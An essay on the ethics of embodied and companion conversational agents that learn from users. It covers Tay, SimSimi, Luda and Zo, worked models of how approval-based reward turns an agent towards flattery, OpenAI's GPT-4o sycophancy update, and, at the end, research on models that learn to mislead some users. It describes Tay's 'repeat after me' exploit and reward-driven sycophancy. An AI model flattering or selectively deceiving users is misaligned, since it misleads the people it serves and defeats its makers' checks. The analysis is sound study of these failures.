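# Embodied Conversational Agents That Learn from Interaction: The Ethical Concerns

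## What is an embodied conversational agent, and what does it mean for one to learn from interaction?

An embodied conversational agent is a computer program that converses with people through a visible face or body, which may be an animated character on a screen or a robot. Such programs work as tutors, customer-service staff, guides in virtual worlds, health coaches and companions. Some behave the same way however long they are used. Others change as people talk to them, and can pick up prejudice, cruelty or a habit of flattery from those people. To judge what is wrong with that and who should prevent it, we first need to know how embodied agents differ from other talking software and how a person's words can alter their later behaviour.

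### Agents, chatbots and avatars

In *Embodied Conversational Interface Agents*, Justine Cassell (2000), a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, defined embodied conversational agents by four abilities. An agent must recognise and respond to both speech and nonverbal signals, and it must produce both. It must handle conversational tasks such as taking turns, giving feedback and repairing misunderstandings. It must also signal the state of the conversation while adding content of its own. A lifelike figure that only talks does not meet this definition. In a book chapter of the same year, *Nudge Nudge Wink Wink*, Cassell names nonverbal behaviour as the feature that distinguishes these agents from older dialogue systems.

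Her example was Rea, a virtual estate agent on a large projection screen. Two cameras tracked the user's head and hands, and a microphone picked up speech. Rea outlined a garden with its hands at the same moment as it mentioned one. It nodded about 200 milliseconds after the user began to speak, and when it finished its turn it looked at the user, lowered its hands and raised its eyebrows.

Later definitions are broader. *Conversational Agents* (Wahde and Virgolin, 2022) applies the term to conversational programs that typically have an animated face or body on a screen, but can also be social robots. *Interactive Communication* (2025) defines an embodied conversational agent as a dialogue system combined with a virtual agent or a robot. By these definitions, a chatbot with a talking head qualifies even if it cannot see the user and never nods.

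Text chatbots and voice assistants have no body, which is why Fung, Bachrach and colleagues (2025) do not count Siri and Alexa as embodied agents in *Embodied AI Agents*, an overview of research at Meta. But the software that chooses the words may be the same in chatbots, voice assistants and embodied agents. Today it is usually a large language model, a neural network that has learned to produce language from large amounts of text. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026) treats an avatar as one of several cues, along with names, voices and emojis, that can lead users to see such a system as human. In the design that Fung and colleagues describe, a speech model produces the words and a separate motion model produces matching facial expressions and gestures. Most of what researchers know about how chatbots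 acquire behaviour therefore also applies to agents with faces.

In research on virtual reality, "avatar" often means a figure that a person steers. *Social Interaction With Agents and Avatars in Immersive Virtual Environments* (2022) calls a figure an avatar if a specific human being directs its behaviour and an agent if an algorithm does. The survey adds that many figures are hybrids, because the software fills in whatever movements the sensors miss, and that a user may be unable to tell which kind of figure is present. By contrast, Thaler, Schlögl and Groth (2021), in *Agent vs. Avatar*, compared four autonomous characters with two that copied a tracked human face, and called all six embodied conversational agents. Makers of AI characters commonly use "avatar" for the visible character through which a program acts and speaks, with no person behind it. This last sense is the one that matters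 for learning, because if a human steers the figure and it insults someone, the insult clearly came from that human.

### An agent that does not learn

Learning from interaction means any lasting change in an agent's behaviour that results from what people say or do to it. Rea kept a running record of what each party had said and whose turn it was, and used the record to choose its next move. Keeping such a record counts as learning only if the record outlives the conversation and affects later ones.

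A commercial product shows that an embodied agent can work without learning. Around 2021, the company Soul Machines was producing on-screen characters called Digital People, which included some parts from the brain model of its simulated infant, BabyX. The company could switch those parts off for some applications, and it called the resulting version a Level 2 Digital Person.

A human author writes this character's dialogue as a large set of if-then rules. Each rule assigns a reply and a new context to something the user might say in a given context. The author also supplies many examples of each type of utterance to train a classifier that sorts what users say. A second set of rules governs emotion. The software estimates the user's mood from their words, the sound of their voice and their face on the webcam. If the user is happy, the character looks happy, and if the user is angry, it looks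 worried.

This product's classifiers use machine learning, but they are trained beforehand on examples that the makers chose and labelled. Nothing a user does afterwards changes the rules. Someone can insult the character all afternoon and keep getting worried looks, and the next user will meet the same character. Even so, in trials the company often found users who feared they had hurt the character's feelings or who formed some bond with it. A convincing show of emotion is therefore not evidence that an agent is learning from the user.

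### Five sources of behaviour

An agent can get its behaviour in at least five ways, and they differ in what a user is able to change.

| Source | What changes | How fast | For whom | Can the maker inspect it first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written by an author | The script, when someone edits it | At the next release | All users | Yes, line by line |
| Replies stored from users | A database of sentences | At once, if nobody reviews new entries | All users | Each entry is legible, but there may be millions |
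| Training on logged conversations | The weights | At the next training run | All users of the new version | The logs by sampling, the model by testing |
| Reinforcement from reward or user feedback | The weights | With each round of training | Usually all users | The reward yes, its effects only by testing |
| Context and memory, with fixed weights | The text that the model receives | By the next reply | Usually one user | The model by testing; the memories do not exist yet |

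**Written rules** are the oldest of these. ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychotherapist of 1966, matched the user's sentence to a pattern and turned it into a reply. Wahde and Virgolin give a later example in which a template catches any sentence of the form "I like X" and answers that the program likes X too. Such a program would agree with a user who likes tormenting foreigners as readily as with one who likes tennis. It only echoes the user and learns nothing, since the template doesn't change. Wahde and Virgolin call such systems interpretable because they consist of parts that a human can read. They also point out that machine learning can be used to build rules, so a readable rule was not necessarily written by a person.

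**Stored replies** let one user's words reach another directly. The program takes the new input, searches an archive of conversations for the most similar sentence, and returns whatever followed that sentence in the archive. One common method, as Wahde and Virgolin explain it, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, one for each word in the dictionary. The number is the word's share of the sentence multiplied by a weight for rarity:

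IDF(w) = log(M / M_w)

Here M is the number of sentences in the archive and M_w the number that contain the word w. In an archive of a million sentences, a word that occurs in half of them has a weight of about 0.7 (using natural logarithms), and a word that occurs in a hundred of them a weight of about 9.2. The program then compares the input U with each stored sentence S by the angle between their two lists, q(U) and q(S):

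similarity(U, S) = q(U) · q(S) / (‖q(U)‖ ‖q(S)‖)

The agent reuses the reply that followed the closest matching sentence. The formula compares only the sentences that came before the replies, so it does not account for whether a reply was true or decent.

If the archive is a fixed collection that the maker bought or assembled, the program learns nothing from its users. Cleverbot, a web chatbot that Rollo Carpenter launched in 2008, adds its own conversations to its archive and replies with what a person once typed in response to the same words from Cleverbot. Around 2016 it was gathering four to seven million interactions a day. At one second each, a person would need more than six weeks to read four million. But if Cleverbot gives an offensive reply, someone can trace it to an entry in the archive and delete that entry.

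**Training on logged conversations** leaves no such entry. A neural network contains weights, numbers that determine how it responds to an input. It learns by imitation. Software gives the network recorded text with some words hidden, then adjusts the weights to make the words people actually used more probable. What a speaker contributed is spread across all the weights, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already had hundreds of billions of them. Wahde and Virgolin call such systems black boxes. The maker can read a sample of the logs and question the finished model, but cannot look up the opinion it will give on a subject nobody tested.

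Whether this counts as learning from interaction depends on whose conversations are used for training. The motion models that Fung and colleagues describe build on more than 4,000 hours of recorded conversation between pairs of people, from over 4,000 participants. An avatar's smile can therefore also be an imitation, though of people who took part in a recording project. When a company trains its next model on its own customers' chats, the model learns from those customers, and this affects how it behaves with everyone who uses it, but its weights do not change between training runs.

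**Reinforcement** trains the agent on scores instead of examples. The model produces replies, something rates them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The ratings can come from paid assessors or from users, and Wahde and Virgolin note that user feedback can be as simple as marking an answer good or bad. Suppose users show the agent their poems, and they approve of praise seven times in ten but of honest criticism four times in ten. Training on those ratings will push the agent towards praise, whatever the poems are like. This is usually called sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them. It can develop even if no user ever wrote a flattering sentence for the agent to copy, so a maker who searches the logs for bad examples could find none. Reviewing the reward rule before training helps somewhat, but a rule such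 as "more approval is better" looks harmless when written down.

**Context and memory** change an agent's behaviour while the model's weights stay fixed. A language model's reply depends on its weights and on the text it receives, which can include earlier parts of the conversation or notes from previous ones. If a user tells a companion character on Monday that his sister is a liar, the software may save a note of it and include that note with his message on Friday. The model then answers as though the sister's dishonesty were an established fact. This counts as learning from interaction because the agent's behaviour towards this user has changed lastingly, even though the weights are the same on both days. Other users are unaffected unless the product shares memories between users. The notes are often plain text that the maker could read, but they are created after release from private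 conversations, so reading them would raise a privacy problem.

Real products mix these sources. A single companion may run on a model trained to imitate recorded dialogue and reinforced with human ratings, keep a memory of its owner, and follow a few written rules that block certain topics. We therefore have to ask separately whether each part of such an agent learns.

### Absorbed values

People describing these changes tend to say that an agent has "picked up" racism or kindness. The phrase can have a definite meaning even if the program believes nothing. An agent's absorbed values are the pattern in what it approves, refuses, praises or insults, to the extent that the pattern comes from the people it learned from. For example, a retrieval program returns an insult because a stranger once typed it after a sentence that closely matches the user's message. The program can insult that user,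 and the next person who asks, without holding any opinion.

The definition requires a pattern because a single reply proves little. Wahde and Virgolin observe that many chatbots give different answers when someone repeats a question, even one about where they were born. An agent that gives one hateful answer in a thousand therefore has to be distinguished from one that gives nine hundred. The pattern must also come from interaction with users. The Level 2 Digital Person responds consistently, for instance with worry when it meets anger, but its authors wrote those responses and its users contributed nothing to them. The best way to establish where a pattern came from would be to train two copies of one agent on different people, say hospice volunteers and the regulars of an abusive forum, and put the same questions to both. Any consistent difference in what the copies praise and refuse would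 then have come from the people who taught them. Outsiders can rarely run that comparison on a commercial model, and it is often uncertain whether an ugly reply came from the users, the original training text or the company's instructions.

The basic worry about agents that learn from the public is who teaches them and when. A company that hires a scriptwriter chooses the writer and reads the script before the public hears it. When an agent learns from its users, anyone who talks to it teaches it, including bored teenagers, lonely people who want agreement, and people who set out to corrupt it, as some users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay did in 2016. Most of them do not know they are teaching it, and nobody has checked whether they are fit to. The company can test the agent thoroughly before release, but the results apply to the agent as it was before users began to change it.

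## What happened when the public could teach an agent?

Several companies have released agents that took their replies from the public. Most were text chatbots, though two of those described here had a visible character. The common account of these cases, in which nasty users corrupt a harmless program, fits the Korean app SimSimi fairly well. It fits Microsoft's Tay less well than Tay's fame suggests, and it does not fit the Korean chatbot Luda at all.

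### SimSimi and Boyfriend Maker

SimSimi is a chat program that the company ISMaker created in 2002. Its name comes from a Korean word for "bored". Users can teach it by entering a phrase and the answer that should follow, and SimSimi may then give that answer to somebody else. Like Cleverbot, it stores replies from users, but people add them deliberately rather than just by chatting with it.

Thailand banned SimSimi in 2012, after users had taught it to swear and to criticise leading politicians. Most parents would object to the swearing, but a bot that repeats rude remarks about a government has arguably learned something its users wanted to say. Brazil's case was less ambiguous. In April 2018, when the public could still teach the app new phrases, people there accused it of sending sexual language, bullying messages and even death threats, and it was popular with children. The developer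 called its suspension in the country inevitable and admitted that it had had a "significant negative social impact in Brazil".

Boyfriend Maker, a dating game from the Japanese studio 36 You Games, may also have used an engine from SimSimi's makers. The player chose hair, clothes and a face for a virtual boyfriend and then chatted with it. The boyfriends looked different, but one chat engine supplied the lines for all of them, at least within a language and market, and it could reuse what it learned from one player in chats with others. The game was rated 4+, but when one player asked what kind of wedding cake the couple would have, the boyfriend answered with a crude description of sex. Players posted such exchanges online, and the technology press reported them. In late November 2012 Apple removed the game from its App Store after reports of references to violent sexual acts and paedophilia.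 A tamer version, Boyfriend Plus, appeared there in April 2013.

A player may have taught the engine the wedding-cake line, but the engine may also have drawn on logs of chats between people, song lyrics and film dialogue. If a player did teach it the line, that player need not have been malicious. An adult who flirts with a virtual boyfriend is using the game more or less as intended. The adult's sentences do harm when the engine repeats them to a six-year-old, and a search for hostile users would not find that adult.

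### How much a few hostile teachers can do

Where the teachers are malicious, there don't have to be many of them. Suppose a bot picks its replies at random from a store that its users have filled. A share h of the users is hostile. Each ordinary user adds one reply to the store and each hostile user adds k replies. If h is 1%, then 10 of every 1,000 users are hostile. If k is 50, those 10 people add 500 replies while the other 990 add 990. Hostile replies are then 500 out of 1,490, or about 34% of the store. In general:

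hostile share = hk / (hk + 1 − h)

Someone who receives five replies from this bot has an 87% chance of getting at least one hostile reply, even though 99% of its teachers meant no harm. If the hostile users taught no more than anyone else (k = 1), they would have contributed only 1% of the store. At k = 99, they would have contributed half. Their effort matters as much as their number, and people who enjoy corrupting a bot will put in more effort than people who are mildly curious about it.

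The model chooses stored phrases at random, but real programs usually look for the one closest to the user's message. This protects a user who asks about gardening if the hostile entries are all about religion, but it also lets a hostile user attach an insult to "hello", which nearly everyone types. The model also assumes that the store starts empty. If the maker first supplies ten clean replies for every user, the hostile share in the example falls from 34% to about 4%. The model also omits filters, moderators, ordinary users who leave in disgust, and newcomers who arrive because they heard that the bot swears.

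It also applies only to stored replies. If a company trains a neural network on its users' messages and 34% of that text is hostile, the network's answers won't necessarily be hostile at the same rate.

### Tay's sixteen hours

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay on Twitter and on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. Tay was a text chatbot that imitated the way Americans aged 18 to 24 write online. According to Microsoft's page about Tay, quoted in OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot*, its main source was anonymised public data that the team had "modeled, cleaned and filtered". Staff, including improvisational comedians, wrote further material. CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot* lists the details Tay tracked about individual users, including nickname, gender, favourite food, ZIP code and relationship status. Microsoft promised that the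 more people chatted with Tay, the smarter it would get.

Tay's technology came from XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot with many millions of users in China. Neff and Nagy (2016), in *Talking to Bots*, describe both programs as storing conversational situations, searching them for one that resembles the current exchange, and ranking the possible answers. If that is right, Tay was closer to Cleverbot than to a modern language model.

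Microsoft took Tay offline after about 16 hours. By then it had sent more than 93,000 tweets, nearly a hundred a minute, which was too many for the staff to have read them all before they went out. Some of the tweets called for genocide, praised Hitler or insulted feminists. Zoe Quinn, a game designer who had been a frequent target of the Gamergate harassment campaign, posted a screenshot of an insult that another user had prompted Tay to send her. She also criticised Tay's makers for not asking how people could use their product to hurt someone.

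### What Tay repeated and what it produced itself

Users dictated many of Tay's worst tweets. A user wrote "repeat after me", Tay replied that it would do its best, the user typed a sentence, and Tay repeated it. In one exchange, a user had it recite a white supremacist slogan. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reproduces another in which a user first tried to coax an antisemitic remark out of Tay through ordinary conversation. Tay answered that it was not one to comment on such issues, so the user switched to "repeat after me". A picture game had a similar weakness. Tay would circle a face in a photograph and caption it, and people sent it photographs of Hitler.

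Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, worked out a timeline on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). A thread about Tay opened at 11:00 on /pol/, a section of the anonymous message board 4chan known for provoking people. For almost six hours its members goaded the bot mostly at random, which Thomas thinks did not poison it. At about 16:50 a Twitter user came across Tay's repeat command, and five minutes later someone posted instructions on the board. By his account, most of the damage came from a feature that anyone could use immediately, without having to teach the bot patiently.

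Other tweets cannot be explained this way. When somebody asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". When asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) also reported that Tay had expressed opposite opinions about Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender television personality.

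Tay first seemed to tell a user that it supported Gamergate. Later it answered questions about the campaign with nearly identical messages saying that Gamergate "sux" and that all genders are equal. The Washington Post suspected that staff had intervened. If so, the later replies reflect the opinions of Microsoft's employees and are not evidence of what Tay had learned.

How many tweets fall into each group is uncertain. The Verge, in an article preserved by the AI Incident Database, searched more than 96,000 of them and concluded that many of the nastiest simply copied users, while some of the weirder ones came unprompted. Davi Ottenheimer said in *Repeat After Me*, a post on his blog flyingpenguin, that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that the objectionable ones were almost always dictation. He published only a small sample, which he called non-random, so this claim is hard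 to check. Microsoft also spent hours deleting tweets, and much of what circulated was screenshots, which can easily leave out the user's command.

### Did Tay learn any of it?

Repeating a sentence counts as learning only if it changes what the agent does later. BuzzFeed News reported that Tay did change, absorbing the abuse and beginning to produce it unprompted. According to PCWorld, many people believed that Tay added the phrases it repeated to its vocabulary, though Microsoft had not explained how the attack worked.

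Thomas at first believed it too, and his original post claimed that repeated text became material for later conversations. He withdrew the claim later that day because he had searched for examples of this and found none. He read the Gervais tweet as an ordinary failure of sentence generation, in which a program joins concepts that often occur together in a large body of text. He suggested that the same process might have produced a tweet saying that Gervais learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity. If he was right, the concepts in the Gervais tweet could have been in Microsoft's data before any user spoke to the bot.

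I find no reason to dismiss Thomas's search, but it doesn't settle the matter.

He had no access to Tay's code, and failing to find reused phrases among deleted tweets is weak evidence that there were none. But those who claim that Tay learned its racism from Twitter have not produced the evidence that would show it, such as a phrase that one user dictated and Tay later repeated, unprompted, to a stranger.

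Trolls can still teach a bot. Exploring Possibility Space quotes a developer whose chatbot turned racist within a day or two of going live. He used the logs to trace its hostility towards Asians to one particularly vitriolic person. He left the bot running, and after some months of other conversation it was much less racist, though it still produced an occasional slur. This is an anecdote from an online forum, but the developer had a log linking the bot's behaviour to the person who taught it, which the Tay story lacks. One would also expect a slow recovery like this if ordinary replies were gradually diluting the hostile ones.

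Still, the idea that Tay reflected society was popular. Neff and Nagy studied 1,000 tweets about the bot, each from a different user, and found two broad reactions. Some people saw Tay as a victim that reflected the dark side of humanity, and others saw it as a threat that foreshadowed a machine takeover. If most of the offensive tweets simply repeated what users dictated, both groups read too much into a function that copied text.

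### Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft's public account shifted over three days. Fortune (2016) reported an early statement that attributed the problem to learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." In an email quoted by Spokane Public Radio (2016), a spokesperson then blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and wrote that a subset of people had mounted a coordinated attack on a vulnerability in Tay. He said the company had tested the bot under many conditions and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack". He accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing it.

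People did share instructions in the message-board threads, which supports the word "coordinated". Coordination explains how the abuse spread, but one person could carry out the attack with three words. Lee did not say what the vulnerability or the oversight was. Thomas argued that the repeat command was a leftover rule that ordinary quality checks should have removed, and he pointed to similar rules in ALICE, an older open-source chatbot. His explanation is plausible, but it is a guess from outside the company.

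Microsoft never published the information needed to decide between these accounts. It did not explain how Tay chose its replies, whether users' messages were stored or changed any weights, how soon a message could affect other users, or which topics Tay's filters covered. When BuzzFeed News asked how the bot worked, the company called the technology part of its "special sauce". Sources at the company told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for vulgarity. Tay also gave safe, canned answers about certain sensitive subjects, such as the killing of Eric Garner by New York police.

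Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online on 30 March during testing. Tay tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police and then got stuck in a loop. According to Fortune (2016), it told itself and several other accounts to slow down and take a rest, tweeting several times a second and filling the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took it offline again.

### XiaoIce and Zo

Lee's post contrasted Tay with XiaoIce, which some 40 million people in China were using, apparently without such scandals. Neff and Nagy infer that functionally similar code can produce very different results on a less public network where people have different habits. The contrast weakened a year later, when Darrow (2017) reported that the Chinese company Tencent had removed two chatbots from its messaging service for politically incorrect answers. XiaoBing, as XiaoIce is known in Chinese, had told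 a user that its "China dream is to go to America". Turing Robot's BabyQ had answered no when someone asked whether it loved the Communist Party. It is unknown whether users taught the bots to say these things. As with SimSimi in Thailand, whether a lesson was bad depended on who was judging.

Microsoft released Tay's English-language successor, Zo, in December 2016. Zo ran on what Microsoft described as a more evolved version of Tay's technology, and the company had programmed it to avoid politics and religion. When a BuzzFeed News reporter mentioned Sarah Palin to Zo in July 2017, it declined to talk politics. But when he asked about healthcare, it replied in its fourth message, according to Neowin, that most people practise "it" peacefully but that the Quran is "very violent". It also gave an opinion on the capture of Osama bin Laden in response to a message containing only his name.

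Nobody had dictated these replies, and Microsoft said it had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt Zo. It said Zo's personality came from publicly available conversations and some private chats. Zo is therefore better evidence than Tay for the worry that a bot can pick up an ugly generalisation from ordinary conversation. The evidence is still thin, because there were only two odd replies and Microsoft called such answers rare.

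Microsoft said it had acted to eliminate this behaviour. It objected that controversial answers would not encourage people to keep talking to Zo. That is a commercial reason, and it would not apply to an offensive answer that users enjoyed. Critics later found that the topic restrictions also made Zo refuse to engage with any mention of the Quran, the Torah or the Middle East, even a friendly one, although it would discuss Christianity. Microsoft shut Zo down in stages during 2019.

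### Luda and the private messages

Luda, also spelled Iruda, was a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. The South Korean company Scatter Lab opened it to the public on Facebook Messenger in December 2020, and it attracted more than 750,000 users in under a month. By early January, users were complaining of vulgar, racist, homophobic and ableist replies.

The findings of South Korea's privacy regulator, summarised in Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, suggest that Luda's problems came from its developer's data and not, as with Tay, from its users. The developer, Scatter Lab, had two other apps, Text At and Science of Love, which had collected users' messages from KakaoTalk, a popular South Korean messaging service. It trained Luda's algorithms on about 9.4 billion of these messages from some 600,000 people. It then put 100 million messages written by women in their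 twenties into a database of replies. When someone wrote to Luda, the program replied with one of those messages.

The women whose sentences Luda used were teaching it without knowing that it existed. They had written to friends and partners, and people say things in private that they would not say to a stranger. A joke between two friends who know each other's views can be an insult when a chatbot sends it to someone else. The stored messages could also have contained many slurs without any trolls adding them. If one in a thousand was a slur, the 100 million messages would have included 100,000.

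The method also created a greater privacy problem than SimSimi or Tay had. Scatter Lab had made no effort to delete or encrypt the names, phone numbers and addresses in the training messages. It had also posted AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub along with 1,431 KakaoTalk messages, which revealed 22 given names, 34 locations and the relationships between some of the people. The apps' terms included the phrase "New Service Development", but the regulator decided that users could not have known from this that their messages would be used for a chatbot, and it penalised the company.

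Scatter Lab withdrew Luda in January 2021 and released a new version in 2022. Filtering users' messages would have done little to fix the original fault, because the offensive material was already in Luda's database at launch.

### Neuro-sama

The streaming character Neuro-sama looks closest to what worries people about embodied agents. A language model supplies its words, an animated girl speaks them aloud, and a live audience on Twitch types messages to it. Twitch temporarily suspended the channel in January 2023, after the character denied the Holocaust.

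The evidence does not show that viewers had taught this agent anything, so it is not a clear case of the public corrupting an agent. The remark could equally have come from the model's original training text or from a leading question a moment earlier, and a clip of it would look the same in each case.

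## How do current companion avatars pick up behaviour from their users?

Companies that offer companion characters now publish more about how their characters learn than Microsoft did about Tay, but seldom enough for anyone to trace a remark to the users who influenced it. Replika, Character.AI, xAI and Meta all train models on their users' conversations or reserve the right to. Replika also asks for ratings and keeps memories of each user. The clearest evidence of how such training affects an agent's behaviour comes from ChatGPT, the text version of Grok, and some models in a laboratory experiment, none of which has a face.

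### What the companies disclose

Replika users talk to a character whose appearance they can customise. According to its *Privacy Policy*, Replika processes messages partly to allow the companion to "learn from your interactions". The company keeps text conversations for 24 months and photos, videos and voice messages for 12. It keeps the companion's memories and diary for as long as the account exists. Users can ask the companion what it knows about them, or open the list of memories and delete entries.

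Users can also rate individual messages. Pressing on a message brings up an upvote and a downvote, and a longer press adds "love", "offensive", "funny" and "meaningless". Replika calls this the easiest way to teach the companion. The app occasionally asks whether the conversation makes the user feel better, the same or worse. Replika says the answers help train the AI for the whole community. One person's answers may therefore affect other people's companions.

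The effect of a rating is harder to establish. Replika says it immediately anonymises feedback and "small portions" of messages, then uses them to train its safety algorithms and improve the chatbot. It tells users that replies come from a mixture of its own language models, other companies' models and scripted dialogue, and it forbids the outside suppliers to train on its customers' data. An upvote could therefore make similar replies more likely for one user, adjust the weights of a model that all users share, or just help staff decide which scripts to keep. In its help pages on feedback, the company doesn't tell users which of these happens.

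Replika's software can also track the user's face and head for augmented reality. The company says that these data never leave the device and that it does not store them. If so, the companion does not learn from a user's wince at a cruel joke, though it may learn from a user pressing "funny".

Character.AI hosts characters that its users write for one another. In 2026 it introduced a test version of Lorebook. According to AI Engineer, this feature lets creators attach places, histories and backstories that carry across chats. Creators write this material, so the characters are not learning it from interaction. If a Character.AI villain is cruel, the most likely reason is that someone wrote it that way.

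Character.AI's privacy policy allows the company to use personal information to train the models underlying its characters, according to a passage quoted in ConductAtlas, a database of policy clauses. Drawing on the company's blog, Ellis (2025) reported in *Character.AI's Kaiju* that its Kaiju language models had gone through reinforcement learning based on user feedback. This second-hand account does not specify which feedback was used or how much weight it carried.

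Opting out of training is not easy. An automated assessment by Terms.Law (2026) found no general right to do so in Character.AI's policy. The company offers an opt-out in the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area, but Martisiute (2026), in *Character AI Privacy Settings Guide*, could not find the setting.

The best source on xAI's animated companion Ani is *The Governance of Intimacy* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which compares the privacy policies and terms of service of six romantic companion services, three Western and three Chinese. All six companies reserved the right to train on what users wrote. Three gave users some way to refuse. Grok, the xAI product that includes Ani, had a switch in its settings, the Chinese service Zhumengdao required users to contact the company, and Maoxiang offered both. Replika had no opt-out specifically for training, but its present policy lets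 users in the UK and the European Economic Area object to any processing based on the company's "legitimate interests", its stated legal basis for training.

Zhan and colleagues argue that these opt-outs mean little when the same companies' terms claim perpetual rights to what users write. xAI's terms include a licence to share user content for "any purpose", which they think conflicts with its privacy policy. xAI also lists feedback among the data it collects. The comparison does not show whether Ani keeps memories, or whether training on conversations with Ani would change the character more than the rest of Grok.

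### How Meta trains its characters

Meta has published far more detail about its method. People can create and share AI characters on Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and the web. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how the company refined the language model behind these characters over 15 versions. Meta tested the first seven internally and released the other eight after a public launch in July 2024. The research covers written chat and generated images, but not talking faces.

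Each round of training begins with logged conversations. Software filters them for privacy and safety and discards messages that nearly duplicate one another. Trained annotators then read a character's description, a conversation and two possible replies, and pick the more engaging reply. From their choices Meta trains a second network, called a reward model, to give any reply a score. The reward model predicts people's preference between two replies A and B from the difference in scores:

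P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If two replies have equal scores, the model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one. If one reply scores a point higher, the predicted chance that people prefer it is about 73%, and with a three-point lead it is about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the annotators' choices as closely as possible. During reinforcement learning, the reward model then scores the chat model's new replies, so a few people's judgements can shape millions of replies they have never read.

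Ordinary users influence the model through their behaviour. Meta tried several signals, including "love" reactions and written complaints. It settled on predicting how likely a user was to give a thumbs-up and how likely they were to continue the conversation within ten minutes. These predictions helped select examples for the next model to imitate. Annotators' preferences remained the main reward because Nie and colleagues found user signals noisy even after much filtering.

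The stated goal was engagement, measured by "breadth" and "depth". In seven-day trials with randomly chosen users, seven of the eight public versions beat the baseline on both measures. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The characters also got better at following their creators' instructions. Success rose from 59.2% to 84.8%, and violations fell from 26.6% to 5.8%.

A user who writes back within ten minutes may be enjoying the conversation, or may be angry, worried or unable to stop. Seven days is also a short time to find out whether a companion is bad for someone. The engagement figures show that Meta's method changed how people used the characters, but they do not measure whether those people were better off.

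### What approval does to honesty

A simple calculation shows how strongly approval can change an agent. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives reply y before training, and r(y) the reward for that reply, here the share of users who approve of it. If training pursued reward alone, the model would end up giving the most popular reply every time. Developers therefore commonly add a penalty for departing from the initial model. Training then looks for new probabilities q(y) that make the following as large as possible:

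average of r(y) − b × average of log(q(y) / p(y))

Both averages are over the replies that the new model would give, and b sets the strength of the penalty. At the best solution, shifting a little probability from one reply to another gains nothing. This means that r(y) − b log(q(y) / p(y)) must have the same value for every reply. Solving for q(y) gives

q(y) = p(y) exp(r(y) / b) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

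Suppose a man tells his companion that he is going to quit his job and open a bar. Before training, the companion gives an honest reply about the risks 80% of the time and a flattering one about his courage 20% of the time. Users approve of the honest reply 60% of the time and the flattering one 80% of the time. If b is 0.1, the honest reply gets a weight of 0.8 × exp(6), or about 323, and the flattering reply gets 0.2 × exp(8), or about 596. After training, the companion flatters him about 65% of the time (596 / 919).

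Most users in this example approved of honesty, but flattery, which was only 20 points more popular, became the usual answer. Average approval rose from 64% to 73%, so someone watching the company's figures would see an improvement.

The result depends heavily on the penalty. With b at 1, flattery rises only from 20% to 23%, but with b at 0.05 it reaches 93%. Repeated training can have the same effect as a weak penalty. If the company takes the trained model as its new starting point and repeats the training with b at 0.1, flattery rises from 65% to 93%, then to 99% after a third round.

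Actual training only approximates the formula, and a language model chooses among countless replies. Under the formula, a reply that starts with zero probability stays at zero. But a language model gives almost any sentence some small probability, and approval can multiply that probability many times over.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT's users saw this happen in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, over 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT has no face, so this example concerns only the language model.

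OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said the GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

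The formula above helps explain how a check can weaken like this. Suppose the total reward combines the approval rates from the earlier example with a quality score, which is 0.8 for the honest reply and 0.5 for the flattering one. If b is 0.1 and approval makes up 20% of the total, the model flatters about 3% of the time. If approval makes up 80%, it flatters about 40% of the time, because the same difference in quality now has less effect on the total reward.

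Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company launched the model because of the users' positive response, a decision it later called wrong. The trial was very unlikely to catch the fault, because it relied on the same kind of user approval that had helped to cause it.

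It is uncertain how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the model's flattery. The update also changed how the model handled memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment. It gave no results for versions with only one of the changes, which would have separated their effects. The incident is therefore good evidence that a large company can release a flattering model while its measures of approval look good, but weaker evidence that user ratings alone caused the flattery.

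### Learning whom to mislead

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined whether training a model on user approval could lead it to behave well with most people and badly with those who reward it for doing so. Such behaviour would be harder to notice than flattery directed at everyone.

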